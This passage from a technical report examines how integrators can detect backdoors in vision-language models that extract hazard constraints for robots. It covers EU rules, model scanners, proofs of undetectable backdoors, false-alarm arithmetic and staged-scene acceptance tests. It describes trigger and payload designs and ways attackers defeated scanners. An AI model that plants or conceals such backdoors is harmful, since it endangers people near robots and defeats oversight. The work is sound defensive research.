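| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Protect safety-critical software and data against corruption | Manufacturer of the machine | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk AI systems resilient to attacks, including poisoned data and models | Provider of the AI system | 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) 2024/2847 | Protect programs against manipulation and check third-party components | Manufacturer of the digital product | 11 December 2027, with some reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |
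| ISO 10218:2025 | Deal with cybersecurity where it affects robot safety | Robot manufacturer (Part 1), integrator (Part 2) | Voluntary, published in 2025 |

As adopted in 2023, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that a machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and to protect that software and data adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

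These rules fit a hacker who alters a robot after delivery better than a model that arrives with a backdoor. When the model is already backdoored, the manufacturer installs the weights itself, so the log of interventions stays empty and the list of installed software is correct. The duty to withstand foreseeable attacks could still apply, since researchers have described attacks through model suppliers for years. The regulation also may not cover all of constraint extraction, because some rules, such as keeping water away from a laptop, may not concern people's safety, although keeping a knife away from a worker clearly does.

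The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A VLM whose weights never change after installation may or may not fit that description. If a manufacturer successfully argued that it doesn't, this provision would not require an outside assessment.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. It doesn't specify which test would be good enough. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The negotiations also dealt with the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, so an integrator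 should check the consolidated text before assuming that Article 15 applies directly to a robot.

The Cyber Resilience Act has the most specific rules on third-party components. Manufacturers must take due care that these components, including free and open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security, and must draw up a bill of materials that covers at least the main software dependencies. A hobbyist who uploads an adapter non-commercially generally has no duties under this law, so the integrator who installs the adapter is responsible for it.

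ISO 10218 is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. Its 2025 edition added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the safety of industrial robots, but the standard isn't a test for backdoors in neural networks.

The reporting duties that began in September 2026 may eventually produce better evidence about real cases. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. An implant used against a customer's robot would probably qualify, but the manufacturer would first have to find it.

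## Tests of scanners that inspect a model before use

Since a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, an integrator also has to examine the model itself. Several research groups have built scanners for this purpose. A scanner takes a finished model, normally without its training data, and reports either whether it seems to have a backdoor or a list of suspicious words.

Some scanners use trigger inversion, a search for an input change that would set off a backdoor if the model had one. Others look for side effects of backdoor training by giving the model ordinary inputs or comparing its weights with those of a trusted version.

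### Attention patterns in large VLMs

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, present what they believe to be the first scanner for complete large VLMs. Such a model cuts a picture into patches and passes them to its language model together with the text. In every layer, the language model gives each patch an attention weight, which determines how much it draws on that patch. EntropyScan reads these weights in the first layer, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and computes a quantity called Tsallis entropy:

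H = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the share of attention on the first patch, and so on. H is higher when attention is more spread out. With four patches at 25% each, H is 0.75. With one patch at 70% and three at 10% each, it is 0.48.

The scanner averages H over the layer's attention heads and the words of the answer for each of 200 ordinary photographs, once with the suspect model and once with its official version. It measures how far each average lies from what is typical for the official model, then calculates the chance that a random photograph deviates more in the suspect model than another does in the official model. A chance of 50% means the two models look alike, and the scanner raises an alarm at 80% or more.

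Ge and colleagues tested 96 backdoored and 96 clean versions of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Otter-3B. Each clean version differed from a backdoored one only in its training data. EntropyScan found 97.3% of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms. A scan took an average of 4.4 seconds on four graphics processors. For comparison, the team adapted an older method, activation clustering, to the same task.

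| Attack | Trigger | Payload | Found by EntropyScan | Found by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, label version | Faint change to the whole image | Wrong name for what the image shows | 87.5% | 9.4% |
| ShadowCast, persuasion version | Faint change to the whole image | Misleading description | 93.8% | 0% |
| ImgTrojan, two versions | Particular images | Compliance with harmful requests | 100% in both | 93.8% and 84.4% |
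| VL-Trojan | Pattern in the image, plus text | A fixed sentence about a banana | 100% | 100% |

VL-Trojan seems to be an easy case, since the older method also detected every VL-Trojan model. EntropyScan missed one in eight models attacked with the label version of ShadowCast, which is the tested attack closest to making a model call a laptop a "box".

The scanner is also less reliable against weak backdoors. For ShadowCast models with an attack success rate of about 95%, the average indicator was 1.00. For models with success rates of 16% and 22%, it was 0.77, below the alarm threshold. A backdoor that worked one time in five would therefore often pass the scan, even though a robot that carried water over a laptop that often would be unsafe.

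Attackers who knew how the scanner worked lowered the average indicator from 0.91 to 0.81, but their success rate also fell from 81% to 70%. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the scanner is resilient, but 0.81 is barely above the threshold, so some individual models probably fell below it and passed.

EntropyScan needs the model's internal attention weights, which a customer of a closed service can't see. It also needs an official version without backdoors, so it doesn't protect against a publisher who planted a backdoor.

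### Searching for a trigger in a text encoder

CLIP, which names the objects in Brunke and colleagues' system, has an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AMDET, a trigger-inversion scanner for the text encoder. They noticed that a trigger word in a backdoored encoder attracts most of the attention, which makes the embeddings of all the words in the sentence nearly the same. AMDET searches for anything that has this effect.

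Trying every possible phrase would take too long, so the scanner searches for a list of numbers that can stand in for a word. It inserts this list at the start of several thousand ordinary image descriptions. It then adjusts the numbers step by step to make the word embeddings in each description more alike and to move the encoder's output away from both its normal output and that of an official version of the model.

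The search can find a trigger even in a clean model. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's own CLIP has inputs that behave like triggers although nobody planted them. They therefore also check the shape of the function that the search minimises, near the point where the search ends. In a backdoored encoder, the function has a smooth, symmetrical minimum there, while around a natural trigger its surface is irregular.

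The test set consisted of 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders from three families. On average, AMDET detected 88.9% of the backdoored ones and took 336 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP and LongCLIP models. It flagged no clean SigLIP models but detected only 79% of the backdoored ones. In further tests on CLIP, apparently with the same thresholds, only 76% of the alarms were correct. If the numbers of clean and backdoored models were again equal, AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean ones. When attackers tried to suppress the telltale similarity, AMDET still detected at least 96% of their models.

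All the triggers in these tests were text, 1 to 15 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each pushed the encoder's output towards one fixed meaning. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the text encoder reads only a fixed list of category names. A mug used as a trigger would reach the system through the image encoder, which AMDET does not scan. Wang and colleagues credit a different inversion method, DECREE, with strong results on image encoders.

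### Counting an object detector's first guesses

An object detector first produces many candidate boxes, many of which cover the same object, and then deletes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a scanner that uses the candidates from before this step.

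The idea is that a clean detector's guesses roughly follow the class frequencies in its training data. If 5% of the labelled objects were bottles, about 5% of the candidates should be bottles too. Training that plants a backdoor disturbs this balance, even on images without the trigger. DistScan runs the detector on a few hundred clean images, discards candidates with almost no confidence, counts the rest by class and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

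D = ½ Σ b_c · ln(b_c ÷ m_c) + ½ Σ r_c · ln(r_c ÷ m_c)

For each class c, b_c is its share of the candidates, r_c is its share of the training data and m_c is the mean of the two. D is zero if b_c and r_c are equal for every class, and the scanner raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested 288 models. They used 18 backdoored models for each combination of attack, detector and dataset, and 18 clean models for each pair of detector and dataset. VOC is a collection of photographs like COCO, but with only 20 classes. The percentages are the shares of backdoored models found.

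| Effect of the trigger | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects disappear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| All objects take one name | 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| False objects appear | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | 83.3% |

Only one setting produced a false alarm, for one clean model out of 18. However, the team chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models it tested, an advantage an integrator with a single suspect model won't have.

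These backdoors were also drastic, since Wang and colleagues kept a model only if its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped below 0.05 when the trigger was present. A backdoor that hides one kind of object probably leaves much less evidence. Suppose that 80 classes each have an equal share of 1.25%. If an implant raises one class's share of the candidates to 25%, D is about 0.074. If it halves the share of laptops instead, D is about 0.0005, less than a hundredth as much. An integrator could notice such a small shift only if clean detectors differed from their training data by even less.

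Some evidence on narrower attacks comes from further tests by Wang and colleagues on 360 models. These tests added attacks that make chosen classes disappear, rename individual objects or add false ones, along with two more detectors, including DETR. On average, a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one 87% of the time with DistScan, 73% with a method that compares two parts of a detector, and 58% with ODSCAN. Guessing would give 50%. The attack that hides certain classes lowered those classes' share of the candidates on clean images, so attacks that make objects disappear can leave a measurable trace.

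ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion scanner from 2024, classified all the models as clean in the main tests by Wang and colleagues. They explain that it searches for a small, single-colour patch that turns one class into another, while their backdoors used other patterns and affected the whole scene. They developed a rival method and tested ODSCAN on attacks it was not designed for, so the result doesn't show that ODSCAN is useless. But the mug that hid objects in Liu and colleagues' experiments isn't a single-colour patch either, so ODSCAN may miss it too.

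DistScan works without the model's weights, but it needs the detector's candidate boxes and the training data's class counts. A contractor could supply false counts. An open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO poses a more basic problem, because it has no fixed list of classes to count.

### Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

Even a fine-tune without a backdoor differs from the public model it started from, so comparing the two helps an integrator only if someone can interpret the differences. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of describing these differences in words.

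Their best method compares the two models' versions of each matrix that writes a layer's results into the model's running state. It subtracts one version from the other and finds the four directions in which they differ most. It then estimates how a push in each direction would change the model's final output and ranks the vocabulary by that effect. If a backdoor makes the model produce text about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of one of these rankings.

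Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model. Three respond to a particular string, one to any question about classical music and one to any question about Elon Musk. Including variants, there were 12 settings, and in 11 of them the best method placed a word describing the hidden behaviour among its first ten words.

Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the method is not a detector, because they knew which word to look for. An integrator who didn't know the word would have to read many lists and decide which words look suspicious, so there is no false-alarm rate to report. Translating directions into words takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once for each base model.

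Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text worked just as well for the unmodified backdoors. It failed when the team trained the backdoored model to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent, though the weight comparison still worked. Other changes to the fine-tune hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the output comparison. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion.

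The team also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One scanning method, which searches the weights for the trigger rather than the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in the control model. The method therefore shows what a fine-tune has learned to recognise, but not whether recognising it causes harmful behaviour. If an honest contractor trains a warehouse robot's model on pictures full of the customer's own mugs, this kind of scanner could report "mug" even though the model has no backdoor.

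### Reading the trigger without running the model

All the methods so far run the suspect model or use its outputs at some stage, apart from the comparison of weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also works from weights alone but tries to name the trigger. The reasoning is that a model that has learned to watch for one word must have changed the matrices that read this word early in the network. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

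σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change in a matrix and x(k) is the form in which the token reaches that matrix in the base model. A large σ means that the fine-tune strongly changed the model's reaction to that token.

The raw ranking is almost useless, because every fine-tune of a given model tends to change its reaction to the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across clean fine-tunes:

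z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

The method repeats this for several early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and returns the token with the highest z among those that consist of at least three letters. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the triggers for the main test. The procedure found a correct piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The integrator needs the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it. Preparing the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor and doesn't have to be repeated for each suspect model. A related test, which checks whether a model has a backdoor at all, wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction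 for different training settings.

Two attackers defeated the method. The first kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised the gap, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. The second trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, which reduced recovery from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one matrix in all eight models trained this way, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.

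Scanners may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites work on classifiers trained to recognise poisoned adapters from their weights. These classifiers separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did little better than chance for one with 7 billion. One such classifier also needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and few integrators would have that many.

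### Implants in the model's code

The backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* sits in the model's code instead of its weights. At one layer, the code changes the model's internal state h into

h′ = h + s · T(x)

where T(x) is 1 if the input text contains a trigger word and 0 otherwise, and s is a fixed vector that pushes the model towards the payload. In one experiment, the payload made LLaVA and Qwen3-VL call harmful images harmless. It worked on every triggered input from two datasets and left accuracy on other inputs unchanged. For a robot, the equivalent would be a VLM that declares a dangerous scene safe.

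Without the trigger word, T(x) in the formula is 0 and the model computes exactly what the original would. EntropyScan and DistScan cannot find the implant because they use only clean inputs, which would produce the same numbers from both models. Comparing the original weights in the two models would show no difference either.

Finding a backdoor by reading the code proved difficult. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners looked at clean and backdoored versions of two model files and chose which they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version for Qwen3-VL and ten chose it for BLIP, an older VLM. Nobody mentioned security. After they were warned that there might be a backdoor, one of the fourteen found it in the Qwen3-VL file and nobody found it in the BLIP file. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but the participants had an easier task than an integrator, who would first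 have to work out which file to read. An integrator who can get the official code could use software to compare it line by line with the copy they received, which doesn't require skill at spotting backdoors.

The same study includes an automatic audit that learns from clean inputs how similar the model's internal states usually are from one layer to the next, then flags inputs that deviate from that pattern. In an image-search task with BLIP, it caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. In a task where the payload made Qwen3-VL refuse harmless requests, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. It also usually identified the word responsible, including for 499 of the 500 triggered inputs in the second task.

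These rates are calculated over inputs, while those for EntropyScan and AMDET are calculated over models. The audit can react only when the trigger is in the input, so running it before use helps only if the tester happens to include the trigger word. According to the study, an attacker could also spread the change over several layers to make it harder to notice.

### A mug as the trigger and a missing laptop as the payload

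None of these tests used a physical object in front of a camera as the trigger, and only DistScan's included the disappearance of objects.

| Method | Access needed | Triggers tested | Nearest payload to a missing hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntropyScan | Internal attention, official model, 200 images | Digital changes to images, text | Wrong name for what the image shows |
| AMDET | Weights, official model, several thousand descriptions | Text | Output moves to one fixed meaning |
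| DistScan | Candidate boxes, training class counts, 200 to 800 images or crops for most tests | Digital patterns | Objects disappear |
| Comparison with the base model | Weights of both models | Strings, topics of a question | Model stops refusing harmful requests |
| Khilar's method | Weights, base model, five clean fine-tunes | Text | Model accepts a user's wrong answer |
| Audit of internal states | Internal states while the model runs | Text | Model refuses harmless requests |

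The form of the trigger should affect EntropyScan and DistScan least, because neither method searches for the trigger. If a backdoor triggered by a mug disturbs the model's attention or class counts as much as one triggered by a digital pattern, they should detect both about equally well. That assumption is reasonable, but backdoors with physical triggers may leave weaker traces, and EntropyScan's results with weak backdoors show that this would matter.

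AMDET and Khilar's method depend much more on the trigger being text. Khilar's method can score every possible token because the vocabulary is finite, but a mug can appear in camera images in endless ways. An integrator could perhaps score several thousand photographs of everyday objects the same way, but nobody has shown that this works.

Scanners have more trouble with a backdoor that makes the VLM omit a hazard. As Petrowitsch and colleagues note, trigger inversion usually requires knowing the attacker's target output or trying every candidate. A VLM that leaves the laptop off a list of hazards still produces an ordinary list, with no fixed sentence for a scanner to search for. The integrator could instead search for inputs that make each kind of object disappear from the list. With the 200 category names that Brunke and colleagues use, and searches as long as AMDET's, this would take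 about 19 hours, which is feasible. False alarms would be a bigger obstacle. If each search had a 1% chance of finding a natural trigger that nobody planted, 87% of clean models would fail at least one search.

Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison of output probabilities lists the words that the suspect model has become more likely to produce. A model that has learned not to mention laptops would be less likely to produce "laptop", so the word wouldn't appear on the list. Their best weight-based method might do better, because it reads every direction forwards and backwards, and reversing a push away from "laptop" gives a push towards it.

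That is only an inference from the design, and the team's closest experiment is a reason for caution. It used a backdoor that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, so the payload was partly the absence of certain words. When the team planted this backdoor with an adapter, refusal words appeared in the readings, but comparison with the control model showed that this was not a real detection.

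### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for two kinds of simple two-layer network with random features. According to Khilar's summary, no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all its weights.

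The proof assumes that two mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer program to solve. One, continuous learning with errors, amounts to spotting a faint wave pattern in random data. The other, sparse principal component analysis, amounts to finding a few related quantities among many noisy ones. No fast solution is known for the cases that matter here, though nobody has proved that none exists. If an auditor could find the backdoor efficiently, the same method would solve one of these problems.

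The attacker in the proof also constructs the weights directly, which a malicious publisher could do but someone who only contributes training data could not. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if ordinary training can teach the model to recognise such a contributor's trigger, the trigger is simple enough to learn, and an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it. Khilar sees the 14 recovered triggers as an example of this, but attackers have defeated the method, which shows that reconstruction can fail in practice even when it is possible in principle.

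Other researchers have extended the theory to larger networks. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues extended it to pretrained image networks, including the vision transformers that many VLMs use to process pictures. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that, for one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail to detect the backdoor. These results rule out a scanner that could certify any model from any publisher as clean, though they do not show that anyone has put such a backdoor into a complete VLM.

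### What an alarm and a clean result are worth

The value of a scan also depends on how common backdoored models are. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, d the scanner's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is correct is

d·p ÷ (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 95 of these along with 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 1.9%, have a backdoor.

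The share of 1 in 1,000 is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If an integrator has a specific reason to suspect a model and puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 20, an alarm from the same scanner is correct half the time.

AMDET detects about 92% of backdoored CLIP models and raises false alarms on about 13% of clean ones. If 1 in 1,000 models were backdoored, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. EntropyScan raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 96 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Ge and colleagues would need to test roughly 3,000 clean models without a single alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and even then about half of the alarms could be wrong.

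A second scanner would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With two independent scanners like the one in the example, about 27% of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. In practice, both scanners might well flag an unusual fine-tune that has no backdoor.

A false alarm need not cause much trouble if an integrator is choosing among several public models, because the integrator can use another one. It causes far more trouble if the flagged model is the only one that recognises the customer's parts, because the contractor would have to repeat the work or somebody would have to find the trigger.

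A clean result is more reassuring when the detection rate is high. At a rate of 95%, the scanner in the example passes 94,910 models, of which 5 have a backdoor, so the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. But researchers have measured such rates only for the attacks in their own tests. If the scanner finds just 20% of the backdoors that hide a laptop when a mug is in view, it passes 80 of the 100 backdoored models, and the risk falls only to about 1 in 1,200.

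No published test gives the detection rate for this kind of backdoor. A clean result is therefore fair evidence against attacks that researchers have already tried on similar models, but very little evidence against a trigger like the mug. EntropyScan is still worth running on a downloaded VLM if the official version is available, because a scan takes seconds. A clean result shouldn't lead the integrator to shorten the search for triggers in staged scenes.

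## Acceptance tests on staged scenes

An integrator can also test a model by its behaviour alone. In an acceptance test, engineers put the finished robot in front of prepared scenes before it goes into service and check the list of hazards it extracts. They don't need the model's weights, so the test also works with closed services. It covers everything between the camera and the list, including altered templates and extra modules, but it is difficult to get the backdoor's trigger into the scene.

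### Why random scenes are not enough

If a share p of all scenes contains the trigger, the chance that n random scenes include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this chance to reach 95%, n must be about 3 ÷ p. If the mug is in 1 scene in 1,000, the integrator needs about 3,000 scenes to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. But the payload may not occur every time the mug appears. The fine-tuned TrojanRobot model had a rate of 32% with its robot's own camera, and at that rate the integrator needs about 9,400 scenes for the same chance of seeing the payload. The hazard must also be present. If a laptop is in one scene in four, independently of the mug, the number rises to about 37,000. Somebody also has to know the correct list for each scene to notice that the laptop is missing.

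These calculations use an invented frequency and overstate the integrator's chance of finding the backdoor. If the attacker picks a mug that nobody at the site owns and brings it in after the test, p is zero. If an integrator tests 3,000 random scenes without a failure, the failure rate in scenes of that kind is probably below 0.1%, but the result doesn't apply to scenes with the mug.

### Adding one object that hides nothing

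A directed test puts possible triggers into the scene on purpose. The integrator sets up a scene with known hazards, records the extracted list, adds one object that hides nothing, and records the list again. No hazard should disappear. If S is the scene, o is the added object and E(S) is the list of constraints, the rule is

E(S) ⊆ E(S + o)

Every constraint on the first list must also be on the second. The second list may be longer, because the added object can itself be a hazard.

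The added object must not cover any part of another object in any camera image, and everything else must stay as it was, including what the gripper holds. The integrator has to leave out of the test, or judge by hand, any object that really does make the scene safer. For example, a lid on the cup keeps the water from reaching the laptop, so a model is right to drop the constraint (laptop, above). A transparent guard in front of a blade may make the blade harmless, even though it hides nothing from the camera.

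The comparison should match constraints by position instead of by name. A model that calls the laptop a "notebook" the second time has made no mistake, whereas one that calls it a "box" and drops the relation "above" has. To catch a region that the model wrongly marks as free, the integrator can compare the safe sets:

C(S + o) ⊆ C(S)

An extra object may shrink the safe set but should not enlarge it, apart from a small tolerance for masks that shift by a few pixels. The caution and rotation answers need a separate check because they don't move the boundary. For AEGIS, the added object has to be well away from the arm's path, because the VLM names only one obstacle and may correctly name the new object if it is closer to the arm.

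Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for two related inputs instead of comparing each output with a known correct answer. *ROSA* (2025) applies the idea to backdoors in ordinary programs. Tools that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs usually look for crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one, so ROSA checks a relation between pairs of inputs instead. The insertion test for hazard lists is a proposal, and none of the studies in this section ran it on a constraint extractor with a known implant.

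### What the search costs

If the integrator tests 1,000 objects against 20 classes of hazard, with 10 views of each combination and one query per view, the test takes 200,000 queries, or about 56 hours at one query per second. The number of queries grows quickly if the trigger may be something other than a single object.

| Possible trigger | Combinations | Queries | Time at one query per second |
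|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 objects | 1,000 | 200,000 | 56 hours |
| One object in one of five states | 5,000 | 1 million | 12 days |
| One of 50,000 words, one view each | 50,000 | 1 million | 12 days |
| Two objects together | 499,500 | 100 million | 3 years |
| One object and one word together | 50 million | 10 billion | 317 years |

The numbers of states and words are invented, but attackers do use triggers of these kinds. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacking vision-language-action models, describes triggers that depend on an object's state, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. It also suggests background details such as a potted plant or a person in a plaid shirt. An integrator who tests only upright cups and closed drawers would miss the state triggers. An and colleagues found words less practical as triggers because the robot models reacted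 weakly to small changes in text. But text triggers worked better than image triggers on the VLMs in *BackdoorVLM*, so a system that passes spoken instructions to a VLM also needs the word test.

Testing several objects at once makes the search much faster. With 20 candidate objects per scene, 50 scenes cover all 1,000 in under three hours. When a hazard disappears, the integrator removes half of the added objects and checks again, repeating this until the cause is found. If a single object is responsible, this takes about five steps. Each scene also tests 190 pairs of objects. With randomly chosen groups, about 7,900 scenes would cover 95% of all pairs, which takes 18 days of queries instead of three years. However, 20 extra objects are hard to arrange without covering anything, and clutter may cause mistakes unrelated to a backdoor.

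Real objects also take time to handle. Testing 1,000 objects with each of 20 hazards takes 5,000 placements in front of a set of fixed cameras if each scene contains four hazards. At a minute per placement, that is about 83 hours of work. But the integrator can reuse the photographs for every later version of the model, as long as the cameras stay the same.

The choice of objects matters more than the number of queries. Testing ordinary cups would probably not reveal the mug backdoor that Liu and colleagues built. The integrator can include every object normally at the site, but not everything a stranger might bring. If the tested objects have a 50% chance of including the trigger, even an otherwise perfect test has only a 50% chance of finding the backdoor.

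### Views that fail together

If a trigger works in 30% of views, ten independent views all miss it with probability

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

Real views are not independent. TrojanRobot's CD, for example, stopped working altogether at steep angles. An object's position matters too. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, the detector in AEGIS, on street photographs to which an image generator had added objects. The objects it missed formed clusters, and whether it missed an object depended more on the object's position than on what the object was.

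In an invented example, a trigger works 60% of the time from low angles and never from high ones. Low and high angles are equally common, so the average is still 30%. If the integrator takes all ten pictures from one randomly chosen angle, the chance of missing the trigger is about 50%. If five pictures come from low angles and five from high ones, the chance falls to about 1%. The integrator should therefore deliberately vary the angle, as well as the distance and lighting.

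### False alarms from models without a backdoor

Ordinary models also break the rule. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects from some photographs into others, such as an elephant into a living room. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector missed a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, or called a chair a couch. On 29 images, they moved the added object across the picture in steps of five pixels. Among positions where it covered no other object, the other detections changed at 4.5% by a loose standard and at 22.4% by the strictest, which also counts tiny shifts of a box.

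Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, turned this into an automatic test called MetaOD. It inserts an object into an image where it overlaps no other object, ignores the detector's result for the inserted object, and checks that all other results stay the same. They ran it on four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and on four public detectors. The other results changed in 38,345 of 292,206 images (13%). In the failures that Wang and Su checked by hand, the detector had either missed an object it found before or reported one that wasn't there. The test took 613 hours and cost $538.

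MetaOD selects positions likely to cause errors, so 13% is higher than an integrator should expect from random placement. In a smaller trial, inserting a bird near existing objects produced 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 at random positions. These detectors are also old, and a current VLM may be more consistent.

However, current robot models still react to irrelevant objects. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five VLAs on four tasks in simulation. They changed the scene or the instruction in five ways, for example by dimming the light, replacing a verb with a synonym or adding an object 10 cm from the target, and compared the arm's paths before and after. When they counted only deviations of more than 30 cm, adding an object caused the most in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. None of the models had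 a known backdoor.

Some metamorphic tests would not help detect a backdoor triggered by a mug. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) describes a test that rotates, shifts, shears and rescales images and checks whether the model still counts the same objects. These changes never bring a new object into view.

An integrator can separate most false alarms from triggers by taking more pictures. Suppose a harmless object makes a clean model miss a given hazard in 4.5% of views, a rate borrowed from Rosenfeld and colleagues, and views are independent. With ten views of each of the 20,000 combinations of object and hazard, the model would miss the hazard at least once in about 7,400 combinations. Taking thirty more views of each of those 7,400 would take another 62 hours. On average, a harmless object would cause one or two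 misses in the thirty new views, while a trigger that works 30% of the time would cause nine. If the integrator investigates only combinations with at least six misses in the new views, about 14 false alarms remain, and 92% of such triggers that reach this round are kept. These figures are calculations, and correlated views would make both false alarms and missed triggers more common.

### Matched pairs and their controls

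If the model stops reporting a hazard when the mug is present, it could still be reacting to clutter rather than to that particular mug. Putting another object of similar size and colour in the same place can distinguish the two. Robot safety benchmarks use such matched pairs for a related purpose.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 51 simulated household scenarios in which each dangerous task has harmless twins that require the same movements. In one scenario, the robot inserts an object into either an ordinary slot or a power socket. If it completes the harmless task but not the dangerous one, clumsiness is a less likely reason for the failure. They also ran such pairs on a real Franka arm. A VLA called π0, trained only on harmless tasks, completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. To test for a backdoor, the integrator would instead keep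 the hazard the same and change only an object that should make no difference.

Chen and colleagues also asked a VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge from the image and the instruction whether a task was dangerous. It recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but none of the property hazards, which involve damage to or loss of belongings. If a model never lists a type of hazard, adding an object can't make that hazard disappear from the list, so the model would pass the insertion test without being tested on that type. The integrator therefore has to confirm that each hazard is on the first list before adding objects.

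Their results also suggest checking the constraint list directly instead of waiting for an accident. On the socket task, a VLA called NORA came within one step of finishing in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for another VLA, VLA-Adapter. Counting only finished runs would make NORA look slightly safer (34% and 36%). Similarly, an arm with a missing constraint may happen not to cross the laptop during a test.

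Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, kept the task and the scene fixed and varied only the stated reason for the task. One instruction, for example, was to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. A VLA called π0.5 completed between 95% and 97% of simulated runs whether the reason was harmless or harmful. Another, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the plain instruction in 19 of 20 runs but failed in all 560 runs where the instruction included a reason. Without the harmless reasons for comparison, it would have looked like a model that refuses harmful requests. In an insertion test, a replacement object provides the same kind of comparison.

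Wording also affects the safety checks. Three text filters caught 92% to 98% of requests that stated the harm bluntly, but at most 6% of those that only implied it. An integrator who tests a constraint extractor with only one description of the scene could miss failures that another description would reveal.

### Tests in simulation

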